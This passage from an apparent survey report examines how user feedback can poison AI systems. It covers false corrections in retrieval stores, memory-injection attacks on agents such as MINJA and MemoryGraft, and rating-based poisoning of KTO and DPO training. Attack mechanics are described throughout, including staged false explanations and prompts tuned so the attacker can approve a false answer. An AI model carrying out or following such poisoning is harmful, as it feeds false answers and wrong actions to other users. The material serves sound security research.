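With three quarters of the answers corrupted, the system did worse on TriviaQA and HotpotQA than it had before the corrections. Contradictory corrections did about as much harm as corrupting half the store, so an honest correction doesn't cancel a false one stored beside it. Blank answers lowered performance on Natural Questions more than any amount of corruption tested, so someone who only wants to make the assistant worse may not need to invent false answers.

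Bang and colleagues describe the decline as gradual and conclude that the method remains useful under moderate corruption. This is fair for average accuracy but, as with the random errors in the EvoRAG tests, it is little help in judging the risk from an attacker with one target. Each test question depends mostly on its own correction, so corrupting a quarter of the corrections mainly endangers a quarter of the questions. Average accuracy would fall gradually even if every false correction ruined the answer to its question.

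The table suggests that many of the false answers failed. On Natural Questions, 75% corruption put about 37 points of accuracy at risk, if it fell evenly across the questions the system could otherwise answer. The system lost 12 of those points, or roughly a third. On HotpotQA, the same calculation gives about half. With 25% corruption on Natural Questions, the system lost only 4% of the accuracy at risk.

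But the false answers in the test were at a disadvantage, because the evidence beside them was not written to support them. An attacker who supplies the evidence would make it agree with his answer. This could matter a lot, because most of PatchRAG's benefit seems to come from the evidence. On Natural Questions, using PatchRAG's score to choose the evidence raised accuracy from 28.7% to 45.6%, and adding the corrected answers to the prompt raised it to 49.8%. The test also measured only whether an answer was right, not how often the model repeated the false answer. The model was Llama-3 8B, a small one from 2024. The paper's discussion of risks covers privacy but not dishonest users.

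### Software that rewrites a correction until it is found

A short correction can easily get lost in a large knowledge base. In *Iterate Until Retrieved*, Hazoom, Patel and colleagues (2026) address this problem for two assistants that their company, Mosaic AI, runs for other businesses. One answers questions and the other assists support engineers with tickets. Each business has its own knowledge base, and the median one holds about 450,000 documents.

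A language model discards comments that contain no reusable fact and turns each of the others into a "factual nugget", a short entry with a title, one to three sentences of text and sometimes a few sample questions. In one example, the assistant told a user that anyone with access to the admin panel could reset a colleague's password. The user replied that in version 8.2 of the portal, only a Workspace Owner could do this and an Analyst could not, and the software created an entry about this restriction.

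It then tests the entry on the live assistant's own search software by adding it to the knowledge base and asking the original question along with three to five paraphrases. If the assistant fails to retrieve and cite the entry for any one of them, another language model rewrites the entry using the failed question, the answer, and the documents retrieved instead. The test then starts again, for up to three rounds. The password entry failed on "user reset isn't working for my team lead" because a general article about resetting your own password ranked higher. The entry passed after the model specified that the rule applies to "another user's" password and added a sample question about a greyed-out reset button.

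All 100 entries in the main test passed the retrieval check within three rounds, 56 of them in the first. The rewriting made a large difference to how often the assistant retrieved an entry for a question that should have used it:

| Questions | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| The questions that prompted the corrections | 67.6% | 97.0% |
| Similar questions from past users | 52.3% | 77.3% |
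| Paraphrases written by a language model | 64.1% | 93.7% |
| Support tickets | 35.1% | 78.2% |

A language model also judged whether the new answers to the similar questions and paraphrases reflected the correction. The share that did was 52.2% with plain entries and 73.4% with rewritten ones.

These tests used corrections from real users and didn't include deliberate lies, but the same process would help an attacker. The black-box attacker in PoisonedRAG couldn't see the competing documents and still had to write text that would be retrieved. Here the software writes the text and has access to those documents. It also adds sample questions, which help the entry get retrieved, as the copied question at the start of a PoisonedRAG text does. The rewriting model has instructions to preserve the correction and add no new facts, so a false claim would remain in the rewritten entry and probably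 read more like official documentation than the original comment did. The loop only checks whether the assistant finds and cites the entry.

The main obstacle for an attacker is human approval. By default, an entry stays unpublished until an administrator or the person responsible for that knowledge approves it. If a business switches to automatic publication, a false correction only has to get past the filter. The attacker would also need access to the assistant, and many of its users are the business's own support staff and product specialists.

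A false entry might be hard to notice once it is published. Hazoom and colleagues put 1,400 random customer questions to the assistant, and only 20 retrieved one of the new entries, all on the same subject as the entry retrieved. Such selective retrieval helps accuracy and limits the damage from a false entry, but an operator who spot-checks random answers would rarely see the false entry.

The researchers also ran a live experiment in which they hid the entries from a random 20% of users for five days. The rate of thumbs-up ratings in this group fell by 11.44% relative to the trend among other users. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.055), but it is some of the best evidence that stored corrections change what real users get.

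### Comments that become facts and instructions

Intel's FLARE, which is unrelated to Microsoft's FLAIR, keeps users' comments in a separate store beside the main knowledge base. A language model first expands each comment so that it makes sense alone (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback*, 2025). For example, "Wrong, it is Donald Trump" becomes a full sentence about who is president of the United States as of 2025. GPT-4o then merges duplicate or conflicting comments. When a new question is similar enough to an old one, FLARE adds the stored facts to the prompt.

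FLARE also extracts general style advice from the comments and inserts it as system-level instructions, which models normally follow more closely than retrieved text. The router attacker could complain that "answers about dropped connections should always begin with the firewall step". If the language model classed this as advice about structure, FLARE would add his comment to the instructions for other customers' questions, which would be prompt injection through the feedback channel. Pelc and colleagues didn't test this attack, and the extraction step might reject such a comment.

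FLARE was tested on a year of real feedback from an internal Intel system, made up of 210 comments that users had left after disliking an answer. For 80 questions reworded from the originals, FLARE retrieved relevant feedback 76 times, or 95%, but the answers used it only 61% of the time. In one case, a user had explained that a manufacturer used models a and b but not c, and the new answer still listed all three. An attacker's comments would presumably also be retrieved but not used sometimes.

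Pelc and colleagues consider this gap a defect and plan to give feedback more priority. They acknowledge that FLARE weights all retrieved comments equally, regardless of the commenter's expertise or whether other feedback agrees. If they closed the gap without fixing the weighting, a false comment would gain as much influence as a true one. For now, there are few enough comments for someone to read them all, as with DECO's ratings.

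*Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (Lian, 2025) describes MARK, a teaching assistant for university courses that lets students rate answers but lets only instructors revise them. When an instructor clicks Save, the revised text goes into the retrieval database immediately. To store a false correction, a student would have to deceive the instructor or get into the instructor's account. There is no sign of a second check before the text would then reach the rest of the class.

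This is probably the safest of the four designs, though an instructor has to do the work. Lian tried MARK in a fluid mechanics course in autumn 2023, but few students used it, so the trial is weak evidence of how well one instructor could keep up with a large class. Lian also presents MARK as a technical support tool for tasks such as setting up a wifi router. A public helpdesk would generate far more feedback than a fluid mechanics class, and the company would face more pressure to automate the approvals.

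### When approved answers feed later ones

With write-back, an attacker might not have to write anything. Suppose the router assistant saves every answer that gets a thumbs-up, and it recommends a particular brand in two out of ten answers when customers ask which wifi extender to buy. A seller of that brand can keep asking until the assistant recommends it, which takes about five tries on average, and approve only that answer. The assistant saves the answer and retrieves it when the next customer asks, which makes it more likely to mention the brand again. If that customer approves the new answer, the assistant saves a second recommendation, this one approved by an honest user.

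Nobody seems to have tested this attack, but Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, measured how strongly a model's own writing can affect its later answers without an attacker. Druck and Smith, who work at the marketing firm Graphite, were interested in AI-written articles on the web. Their most realistic design began with a pool of real web pages that ChatGPT had cited. In each round, the model used the most relevant passages in the pool to produce ten answers to a question. They then had it expand one of those answers into an article, which they added to the pool. They repeated this for up to 30 rounds.

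The questions had no single right answer, such as which restaurants in a city are best. A question that compares named things counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same ones. With GPT-5.2 Chat, 2% of 101 such questions had collapsed at the start and 77% at the end. No collapse occurred without the model's own articles. Across three designs and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse.

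In a second design, Druck and Smith replaced one of the original pages with a model-written article in each round. The share of collapsed questions rose from 3% to 23% after the first replacement, so a single article could be enough to make a question collapse. When they replaced every page at once, the share reached only 29%. The models also cited their own articles more often than expected from the articles' share of the sources, even after Druck and Smith controlled for quality.

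Chance partly determined which names survived. When the system was asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a video site, a name that had been in half the answers ended up in all of them, while another that had been common at first disappeared. Nine runs of the same question produced nine different sets of surviving names. An attacker who controls which answer the system saves in an early round could therefore have a lasting influence on the outcome.

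The effect could be weaker in a real support assistant, where honest customers would approve other answers and the company would keep adding documents that the model hadn't written. Operators can also be stricter about what they save. In a test in *Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025), automatic checks cut the number of saved answers from 500 to 140. Druck and Smith studied how answers become uniform, not how they become false, and they left out factual questions because those should have uniform answers anyway. Their results are more relevant to the seller's chances of promoting an extender than to the firewall attack.

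*Bias Amplification in RAG* (2025) describes a deliberate version of the loop, in which the attacker tries to make a model more prejudiced. He first plants biased documents. The model answers a question using them, and a detector checks whether the answer $y$ shows the intended bias against a target group. If it does, the attacker generates a new document from the biased answer, gives it a weight that grows with the strength of the bias, and adds it to the knowledge base:

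$$K'_{t+1}=K'_t\cup d_{feedback}$$

The next answers can then draw on this document too.

The attacker needs far more access than a customer has. He adds documents directly, manipulates their embeddings and their order in the index, and designs the prompt that presents them to the model. The attack doesn't use ratings, and "feedback" here means text that the attacker feeds back into the store. In a write-back system, a dishonest rater could do the detector's job by approving only the biased answers, which the system would then save. The rater would still have no control over the embeddings, the index or the prompt.

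The experiments also don't separate the effect of the loop from that of the documents planted at the start. The paper gives a formula for how bias accumulates, with an amplification factor and an increment for each step, but it reports results only before and after poisoning, not for individual rounds. After the attack, DeepSeek-R1 chose the biased option on 60% of the age questions from StereoSet, a collection of questions about stereotypes. Druck and Smith's simulations are better evidence that such a loop can strengthen itself, though they measured a different outcome.

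### No complete attack so far

No one appears to have published an experiment in which an attacker with an ordinary account used ratings alone to make a complete RAG system give other users false answers. The nearest is *LLM Hypnosis*, in which a single user with no special access changed a model's behaviour for everyone through prompts, upvotes and downvotes. That attack changes the model's weights during training and doesn't involve a document store.

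Recent research on poisoned documents still mostly doesn't examine how attackers get them into the system. Some attacks covered in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) use "feedback", but this generally means the system's replies, which attackers study to improve their text.

*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) describes an attacker whose access is closer to that of an ordinary customer. He asks the chatbot six questions through its public interface to learn which evidence and sources it relies on. He then writes one document, titled with the target question and containing no commands, and adds it to the knowledge base. The paper assumes he can add the document, although the chat interface doesn't allow it. A system that published corrections automatically might give him a way to do so.

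*ToxicRAG* (2026) also assumes that the attacker can add a text. Its instructions for improving a planted passage are to emphasise that the old answer is out of date and that several authorities now agree on the new one. Honest corrections often make the same argument, so such an attack would look quite natural in a feedback form.

There also seems to be no public record of anyone poisoning a live RAG system through its feedback. The security firm Trail of Bits found related weaknesses in Ask Astro, an open-source RAG chatbot. Its *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) reports four issues, whose possible consequences include poisoned output and inaccurate document ingestion. The audit found ways an attack could happen, but no evidence that one had.

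The lack of known incidents is only weak evidence that the attack is difficult. Many systems that store corrections are private, and a company that found a false correction might delete it without reporting it. It would also be hard to prove that the person who submitted it was lying rather than mistaken.

The experiments with honest feedback give a rough idea of how often a false correction would affect later answers once a system had accepted it. Hazoom and colleagues found that 73% of later answers to related questions reflected a rewritten correction, and in FLARE the answers used stored feedback 61% of the time. A false correction might affect fewer answers if it contradicts good documents, or more if the attacker words it carefully. Nobody has measured how often false corrections would be accepted, which is probably the most important number for a system with human approval.

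## Past interactions that an agent stores and reuses

Stored corrections affect the router assistant's answers, and if the assistant is an agent that also carries out tasks, its records of earlier tasks affect its actions. To send a customer a new power adapter, it might look up the router model, search the parts catalogue and place an order. When the next customer needs an adapter, it largely repeats the recorded steps, so a bad record can lead to a wrong order as well as a wrong answer.

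### How a task becomes an example

A record is a pair $(q,R_q)$, where $q$ is the request and $R_q$ is the reasoning and actions that followed. For a new request, the agent finds the $k$ most similar stored requests and puts those records into the prompt as worked examples. The model then generates its own steps. If the agent judges the task a success, it adds the new pair to its memory $\mathcal{M}$:

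$$\mathcal{M}\leftarrow\mathcal{M}\cup\{(q,R_q)\}$$

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls agents' tendency to copy retrieved records "experience-following" and describes how errors in old records spread to similar tasks.

Some agents ask the user whether an interaction succeeded, while others use an automatic score or only check that nothing crashed. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes self-improving agents that treat every step completed without an error as validated and build later versions of a skill on it. An order for the wrong adapter would pass that check. Some agents store every interaction without judging whether it succeeded.

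A user without write access to an agent's memory can still influence both the stored record of a task and the judgment of whether it succeeded. The user writes the request, and anything in it can end up in the agent's reasoning. If the agent relies on user approval to judge success, the user also decides whether the task counts as a success, because the person who requests a task also rates it.

An attacker's record reaches other people only if they share a memory with him. *MemPoison* (2026) gives the example of workplace assistants on Slack and Discord that summarise a group's conversation into a common store, so any member's messages can affect the answers other members get. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker would have to hijack an account or plant text in something the victim's agent reads.

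### MINJA: poisoning a shared memory by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user can poison an agent's shared memory just by making requests. The attacker can't edit the memory directly or alter anyone else's request. The attack, MINJA, makes the agent treat a request about one thing as a request about another. For example, a doctor who asks about patient A gets patient B's data, or a shopper who wants a toothbrush gets floss picks.

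The agent has to generate the poisoned record itself, and an ordinary question about patient A would not lead it to patient B. So the attacker adds a false explanation to the question, such as that A's data have moved to B's file. The agent repeats this as its first step of reasoning and continues with B's file. The resulting record contains an odd-looking question, and a normal question about A might not retrieve it. The attacker therefore asks again with a little less of the explanation, and the agent uses the earlier record as an example to fill in the missing part. After four or five rounds, the question contains none of the explanation, and the false step appears only in the agent's stored reasoning.

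Dong and colleagues tested this on three agents, with nine pairs of victim and target in each setting. For each pair, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 honest ones. Then they asked new questions about the victim:

| Agent and task | Injections that succeeded | New questions that got the attacker's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, patients swapped (GPT-4) | 95.6% | 57.0% |
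| Hospital records, drugs swapped (GPT-4) | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Web shopping (GPT-4) | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Web shopping (GPT-4o) | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions (GPT-4 and GPT-4o, same result) | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages are 98.2% and 76.8%. On the hospital and shopping tasks, performance on unrelated requests fell by less than 2% on average, so an operator who watched only overall performance would probably notice nothing.

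User ratings play a smaller part in MINJA than its threat model suggests. In that model, the user's feedback after each task determines whether the agent keeps the record. In the experiments, the shopping agent kept only the tasks that the user would judge successful, and the other two agents kept everything. An honest shopper who had asked for a toothbrush wouldn't approve floss picks, so the attacker presumably has to approve them himself, which would be feedback poisoning. But Dong and colleagues count an injection as successful when the agent produces the false reasoning, so their 98% success rate doesn't measure how often a dishonest approval would get a record accepted.

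The tests also let the attacker add many records. In the patient test, the attacker submitted each of the 15 attack questions five times, with less of the explanation each time. If the agent saved every version, the memory held about 75 poisoned records and only 54 honest ones. In another test with three of the patient pairs, raising the number of honest questions from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. The same change had little effect on the drug and shopping attacks, whose success rates stayed above 80%. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions about patients are short and similar, so honest records about other patients crowd out the poisoned ones.

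### When honest records are already there

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) reran MINJA on a hospital agent under varied conditions. They used one pair of patients, one target question and 50 wordings of the false explanation. With an empty memory and two attack questions, the agent used the wrong patient's data 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B.

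Sunil and colleagues then put six honest records into the memory before the attack, four of them general health questions and two about the victim. The attack's success rate fell to about 6% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama. Doubling the attack questions from two to four made no significant difference. They attribute the low success rate to the way the agent searches its memory, which compares requests letter by letter. The target question mentions only the victim's number, so honest records that mention only that number match it more closely than poisoned ones that mention both patients.

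Six honest records gave more protection here than 100 did against the drug and shopping attacks. One likely reason is that Dong and colleagues chose honest questions that had nothing to do with the victim, while two of the six records in the rerun were about the targeted patient. The attacker in the rerun also planted far fewer records. So neither result gives a general success rate, which probably depends on how many honest records concern the target. Sunil and colleagues point out that a real hospital system could hold millions of records. That would protect a patient with a long history, but perhaps not a new one. At the router company, an attacker would do best to target a newly launched model that nobody has asked about.

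In this study, which did not involve ratings, the number of examples the agent retrieved also mattered. When it retrieved ten instead of three, the attack's success rate against the memory with honest records rose from 6% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27% for Llama, because lower-ranked poisoned records also reached the prompt.

### Why storing a record is easier than changing behaviour

With three retrieved examples, the Llama agent accepted nearly every injection but never acted on one. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) separates three stages that help explain this result. The poison must get into memory, a later request must retrieve it, and it must then change what the agent does.

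The attacker controls most of the first stage, because he writes the request. In MINJA, his own earlier records are also the closest examples, so the model only has to repeat them. At the later stages, someone else writes the request, honest records compete with the planted ones for space in the prompt, and the model may follow the honest ones instead. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that later requests close to the attacker's topic retrieved one kind of planted memory 90% to 95% of the time, while distant requests retrieved it 3% to 8% of the time.

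Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured all three stages on newer systems. They built sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, and tried five memory systems. The poison arrived once, as text added to the result of a tool the agent had used, and the agent then carried on with ordinary tasks. No user rated anything. In the hardest setting, the memory already contained about 50 sessions of honest conversation:

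| Memory system | Poison stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Share of those in which the agent followed it | All later tasks in which the agent followed it | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 38% | 12% | 4.7% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5% | 29% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Letta | 96% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 48% | 19% | 13% | 2.6% | 22% |
| Memora | 97% | 44% | 12% | 5.3% | 45% |

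With A-MEM, the agent retrieved the poison in 38% of later tasks and followed it in 12% of those, or 4.7% of all later tasks. The honest history helped mainly by reducing retrieval of the poison. Compared with the same tasks without the history, retrieval fell by more than 30 percentage points for A-MEM and Memora, while the chance of following a retrieved poison hardly changed. All five systems did better with the history. The rates in the last column are still a concern, because an agent that does many tasks needs to go wrong only once to send money to the wrong account.

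The systems differ because they process what they store. Graphiti keeps full episodes but returns short facts about how things are related. In one banking run, the stored episode contained the poison word for word, but the returned facts omitted it. Mem0 extracts facts from each session before saving anything, which may be why it lost about half the poison at the start.

These figures suggest that when a rating only decides which records the agent keeps, a dishonest thumbs-up helps an attacker with storage, which was already the easiest stage. Storage was easy partly because most of the agents in these experiments kept nearly everything. A dishonest thumbs-up would help an attacker more in a system that is strict about which records it stores, or in one that retrieves highly rated records first.

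After an agent follows a poisoned record, it may save the new task too, copying the poison into another record. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five memory systems. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a similar cycle without an attacker in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. An agent infers a faulty rule from experience, acts on it, and infers the same rule again from the result, so the error can outlast the record that started it.

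### Forged records of success

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that bypasses the judgement of whether a task succeeded by planting records already marked as successes. It targets DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent that sometimes runs code it finds in documentation. The attacker supplies a document, such as a project's README file, whose code builds a store of past experiences in the folder where the agent keeps its memory. The store holds 100 sound records and 10 that recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a check on the data and marking it as passed. The unsafe records are labelled "validated" and "safe".

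The researchers then put 12 ordinary requests to the agent and counted the records it retrieved. If request $i$ brings up $t_i$ records, of which $p_i$ are poisoned, the poisoned share is

$$\mathrm{PRP}=\frac{\sum_i p_i}{\sum_i t_i}=\frac{23}{48}=47.9\%$$

The poisoned records made up 9% of the store, but the agent retrieved them about five times as often as chance would predict. The agent searches both by keyword and by meaning and uses the top three results from each search, so a poisoned record needs to rank in the top three in only one of them.

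This measures retrieval. Srivastava and He say that the agent then adopts the shortcuts, but they don't report how often, and in MemoryDojo the agent usually ignored the poison it retrieved. Srivastava and He's test is also small, and they wrote the requests, the bad records and the 100 sound records that competed with them. Several requests were on the same subjects as the bad records, such as anonymising data.

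No user ratings were involved, but the labels imitate what a rating would provide. An attacker who can get a real thumbs-up doesn't need to forge one or persuade an agent to run his code. Srivastava and He didn't compare records with and without the labels, so it isn't clear whether the claim of success made any difference.

### Choosing which true records survive

Ratings can also do harm by affecting which genuine records stay in memory. Suppose the router agent has handled many dropped connections. In some cases it reset the router at once and the customer was happy. In others it first checked for a backup of the customer's settings, found none, and chose a slower fix that preserved them. If only the records of quick resets stay in memory, the agent may learn to reset every router immediately, even though all of those records are genuine.

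Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, tested this kind of manipulation separately from false content. Their agent turns a set of experiences into a stored policy and then answers new questions using it. They changed one thing at a time and counted only questions that the agent got right both without any memory and with a clean one. This is the share of those questions on which it switched to the bad behaviour, for the least and most affected of six models, when the agent chose from a list of actions:

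| What the researchers changed | Least affected model | Most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Content: they wrote the memory themselves | 20.4% | 90.6% |
| Evidence: they replaced some experiences with invented ones | 19.1% | 78.5% |
| Scope: the experiences were true but came from too narrow a context | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Selection: they kept a different subset of the same true experiences | 52.4% | 84.3% |
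| Order: they kept the same experiences but presented them in a different order | 37.1% | 95.1% |

Claude-Sonnet-5 was the least affected in every row and Gemini-3.7-Flash the most, but the comparison is rough because each model had its own set of eligible questions. Claude resisted false content fairly well but answered about half the questions incorrectly when the researchers chose which true experiences it kept. A model can reject a false statement that conflicts with its existing knowledge, but a biased selection of true statements creates much less conflict.

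The missing records caused the drop in accuracy. When Pan and colleagues gave the agent the full set of experiences, it answered 94% of the same questions correctly with Claude, compared with 48% when it had only the biased subset. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it answered 96% correctly with the full set and 29% with the subset.

The researchers chose the subsets and their order themselves, and no users rated anything. An attacker with a few accounts would have much less control. He can usually rate only his own tasks, so he can't vote down the careful records that other customers produced. But if the memory has a fixed size, he could fill it with genuine quick resets and push the careful records out, much as six new ratings displace the old ones in FLAIR. He can also choose when to submit the resets. Nobody has measured how much of this effect he could achieve.

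### Lessons that are right only where the agent learned them

Honest ratings can also lead an agent to store a record that later does harm. A customer's old security software may clash with the router's firewall, making it right for him to switch the firewall off. He gives the advice a thumbs-up, and any technician who checked the case would agree. But if the agent then stores the rule "for dropped connections, switch off the firewall", it gives other customers the same bad advice as in the earlier attacks.

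*OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on agents that reflect on past tasks and write general rules for themselves. The attacker submits unusual problems in which an unusual method is correct, and describes a disaster that would follow from doing anything else, which pushes the agent towards a strict rule. In one example, the attacker describes trips ruined by a hurricane and a blizzard because nobody had checked the forecast. The agent then checks the weather before booking a flight to an indoor business meeting. In a medical example, the agent learns to prefer the diagnosis with the worst consequences and picks dengue fever for a patient with chikungunya, a milder disease with similar symptoms.

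The researchers gave a GPT-4o agent ten such cases and then tested it on ordinary questions. They counted the maths and medicine questions that the agent got wrong because of the attack, and the tool-use tasks in which it took unnecessary steps.

| What the attacker submits | Maths | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unusual problem alone | 8.9% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| The problem and its correct solution | 14.6% | 10.3% | 17.5% |
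| The problem, the solution and the disaster | 59.1% | 52.0% | 71.9% |

The attack also worked on a newer model. An agent running on GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the maths questions correctly when it learned from normal experience, and 28.6% after the attack. In medicine, its accuracy fell from 93.1% to 69.4%.

The middle row of the table best matches an honest approval, and the effect there was modest. The strong version of the attack depends on the invented disaster. A customer who pressed thumbs-up because the fix worked might not care about a dramatic warning attached to it, but a careful reviewer might well find the warning odd. The attacker's cases also need to make up most of what the agent reflects on. When Wang and colleagues mixed normal cases with the attacker's, a small share of the attacker's cases had little effect, and success was highest when there were no normal ones. In a busy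 shared memory, other customers' ordinary problems would therefore provide some protection.

Users didn't rate anything in these tests either. The attacker submitted his cases through normal conversation, and the agent decided for itself what to learn. The paper's formula for the chance of a failure on a new task $x$ adds a fourth factor to the three stages above:

$$P(\text{fail}\mid x)\approx P(\text{stored})\cdot P(\text{retrieved}\mid x)\cdot P(\text{applied}\mid x)\cdot\big(1-S(x)\big)$$

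Here $S(x)$ is 1 if the method works on the new task and 0 if it doesn't. A customer's rating is evidence about whether the method worked on his own task, but it contains almost no information about $S(x)$ for anyone else. Asking additional honest customers with the same unusual software would only produce more thumbs-ups.

An attacker can exploit an agent's own security in a similar way. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that learns a new rule each time it observes a harmful episode. The attacker causes a real harmful episode, and the defence stores a rule that blocks that attack but later stops the agent from doing legitimate work.

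## Ratings that train the language model

The router company can also use its customers' ratings to train the language model, which leaves no stored record to delete. Each rating slightly changes a huge number of weights, and nobody can later identify the part of the model that a particular rating changed.

### How a thumbs-up becomes a training example

Older methods of preference tuning need a person to compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, but customers usually see only one answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that learns from single ratings. Each training example is a question, an answer and a label, good or bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists thumbs ratings from live products as one source of such labels. Star ratings can also be used, with four or five stars counting as good and one or two as bad. The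 router company could therefore turn its log of ratings into a training file with little work.

KTO compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the quantity

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

is positive if the answer has become more likely since training began, and negative if it has become less likely. Let $f$ be 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. In the notation of *LLM Hypnosis*, training then tries to minimise

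$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y)-z_0(x)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, $\beta$ controls how quickly the gains level off, and $z_0$ measures how far the model's answers in general have drifted from the old ones. The formula rewards the model for making an approved answer more likely by more than the general drift, and a disapproved one less likely, whether or not the answer is true. Subtracting the drift keeps the model from scoring well by changing everything at once.

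DPO, the most popular of the comparison methods, uses the same $r_\theta$ but needs a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

An operator can also train a separate reward model on the ratings and use its scores to train the chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart reactions that users leave on its assistant's messages. The researchers acknowledge that user feedback is occasionally adversarial, but they kept the adversarial examples in the training data and relied on a separate safety reward to limit the damage. A safety reward might penalize a model that had learned to help with crimes, but it probably wouldn't penalize a false statement about a router.

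Attackers cannot use ratings to poison training in which a fixed rule scores the answers, for example by checking a solution to a maths problem. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that such training uses no outside ratings.

### Approving only the false answer

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* has an ordinary account. He chooses the question and the rating, but the model generates the answer. This seems like a serious obstacle, because if the assistant never recommends switching off the firewall, he has no false answer to approve.

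The attacker gets around this by including a true answer and a false one in his question and asking the model to pick one at random. The model sometimes gives the false answer. He approves it when it appears and disapproves of the true one. In effect, he has written the training example himself, since the model only repeats a sentence he supplied.

A prompt that produces the false answer about half the time works best. To see why, suppose that the model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability $p$. Training on a thumbs-up for the false answer raises its score relative to the true one by an amount proportional to $1-p$, because an answer that is almost certain already has little room to become more likely. But the attacker can approve the false answer only when it appears, which happens a share $p$ of the time. The average gain per attempt is therefore proportional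 to

$$p(1-p)$$

which is largest at $p=1/2$, where it equals 0.25. At $p=0.01$ or $p=0.99$ it is about 0.01, or 25 times weaker. Disapproving of the true answers adds the same amount again, so the best value of $p$ stays the same. (The paper also attributes the strong signal to $r_\theta$ being near zero, but at the start of training $r_\theta$ is zero for every answer, so this can't be what makes one prompt better than another.)

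Getting the right mixture was easy. Zephyr-7B-beta, the main model in the study, gave the false answer 68% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-7B gave it 47% of the time. The rate was 43% for GPT-5, which the researchers used only to check this step.

The attacker's harder task is to make the approval change what the model tells other people, who ask a plain question with no mention of a random choice. In the stronger of the two versions the researchers tried, the attacker adds the plain question to the end of his prompt, so that the training example links that question more directly to the false answer.

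### What two hundred poisoned examples achieved

In the standard experiment, the researchers used KTO to train the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preference data. A script assembled the questions, answers and ratings in the poisoned examples, so nobody attacked a live service.

The false content included invented animals, false financial news (such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500), and code that doesn't check whether it is connected to the genuine website. The researchers tested each kind first with multiple-choice questions that offered a healthy answer and a poisoned one, and then with open-ended questions, which are much closer to what a customer would ask.

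| False content | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, basic attack | rose from 5% to 51% | no lasting effect |
| Invented animals, plain question added | rose from 5% to 65% | no lasting effect |
| Financial news | rose from 34% to 80.7% | no lasting effect |
| Insecure code | rose to 53% | 60% |

A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the poisoned one half the time. The 51% for invented animals therefore means that the model went from reliably rejecting the false claim to choosing at about chance, a large change but well short of reliably accepting it. The result for financial news is clearer, though this small model started at 34%, so it was not reliably rejecting the false news to begin with.

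Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a company that ran only standard benchmarks after training would probably notice nothing.

### Where the attack was weak

The insecure code is the only case in which the false content appeared regularly in open-ended answers at these volumes. For the animals and the financial news, the researchers tried datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with up to 40% poisoned, and the model went back to its original answers. When they poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples in a preliminary test, 16% of the open-ended answers contained the false content, but few attackers could supply half the feedback that a busy service trains on.

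When the researchers let the attacker write training examples directly, pairing the plain question with the false answer, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers, again with 10% of 2,000 examples poisoned. The attack's lower success through ratings therefore seems to come mostly from having to teach the false answer through an artificial question, rather than from KTO itself.

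The researchers suggest that code was different because it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to overturn its knowledge with a new claim. Programmers sometimes switch off that check, and the model had presumably seen plenty of examples. If the researchers are right, the firewall advice would be a better target than an invented product, because technicians sometimes tell people to disable a firewall as a test.

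The results with DPO were also much weaker. On the invented animals, the figures were 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. The paper calls this comparable to KTO, which is hard to accept because KTO reached 51% and 65% with the same prompts and data. From the wording, the 11% could be a rate or an increase over the untrained model, but DPO was far less affected either way.

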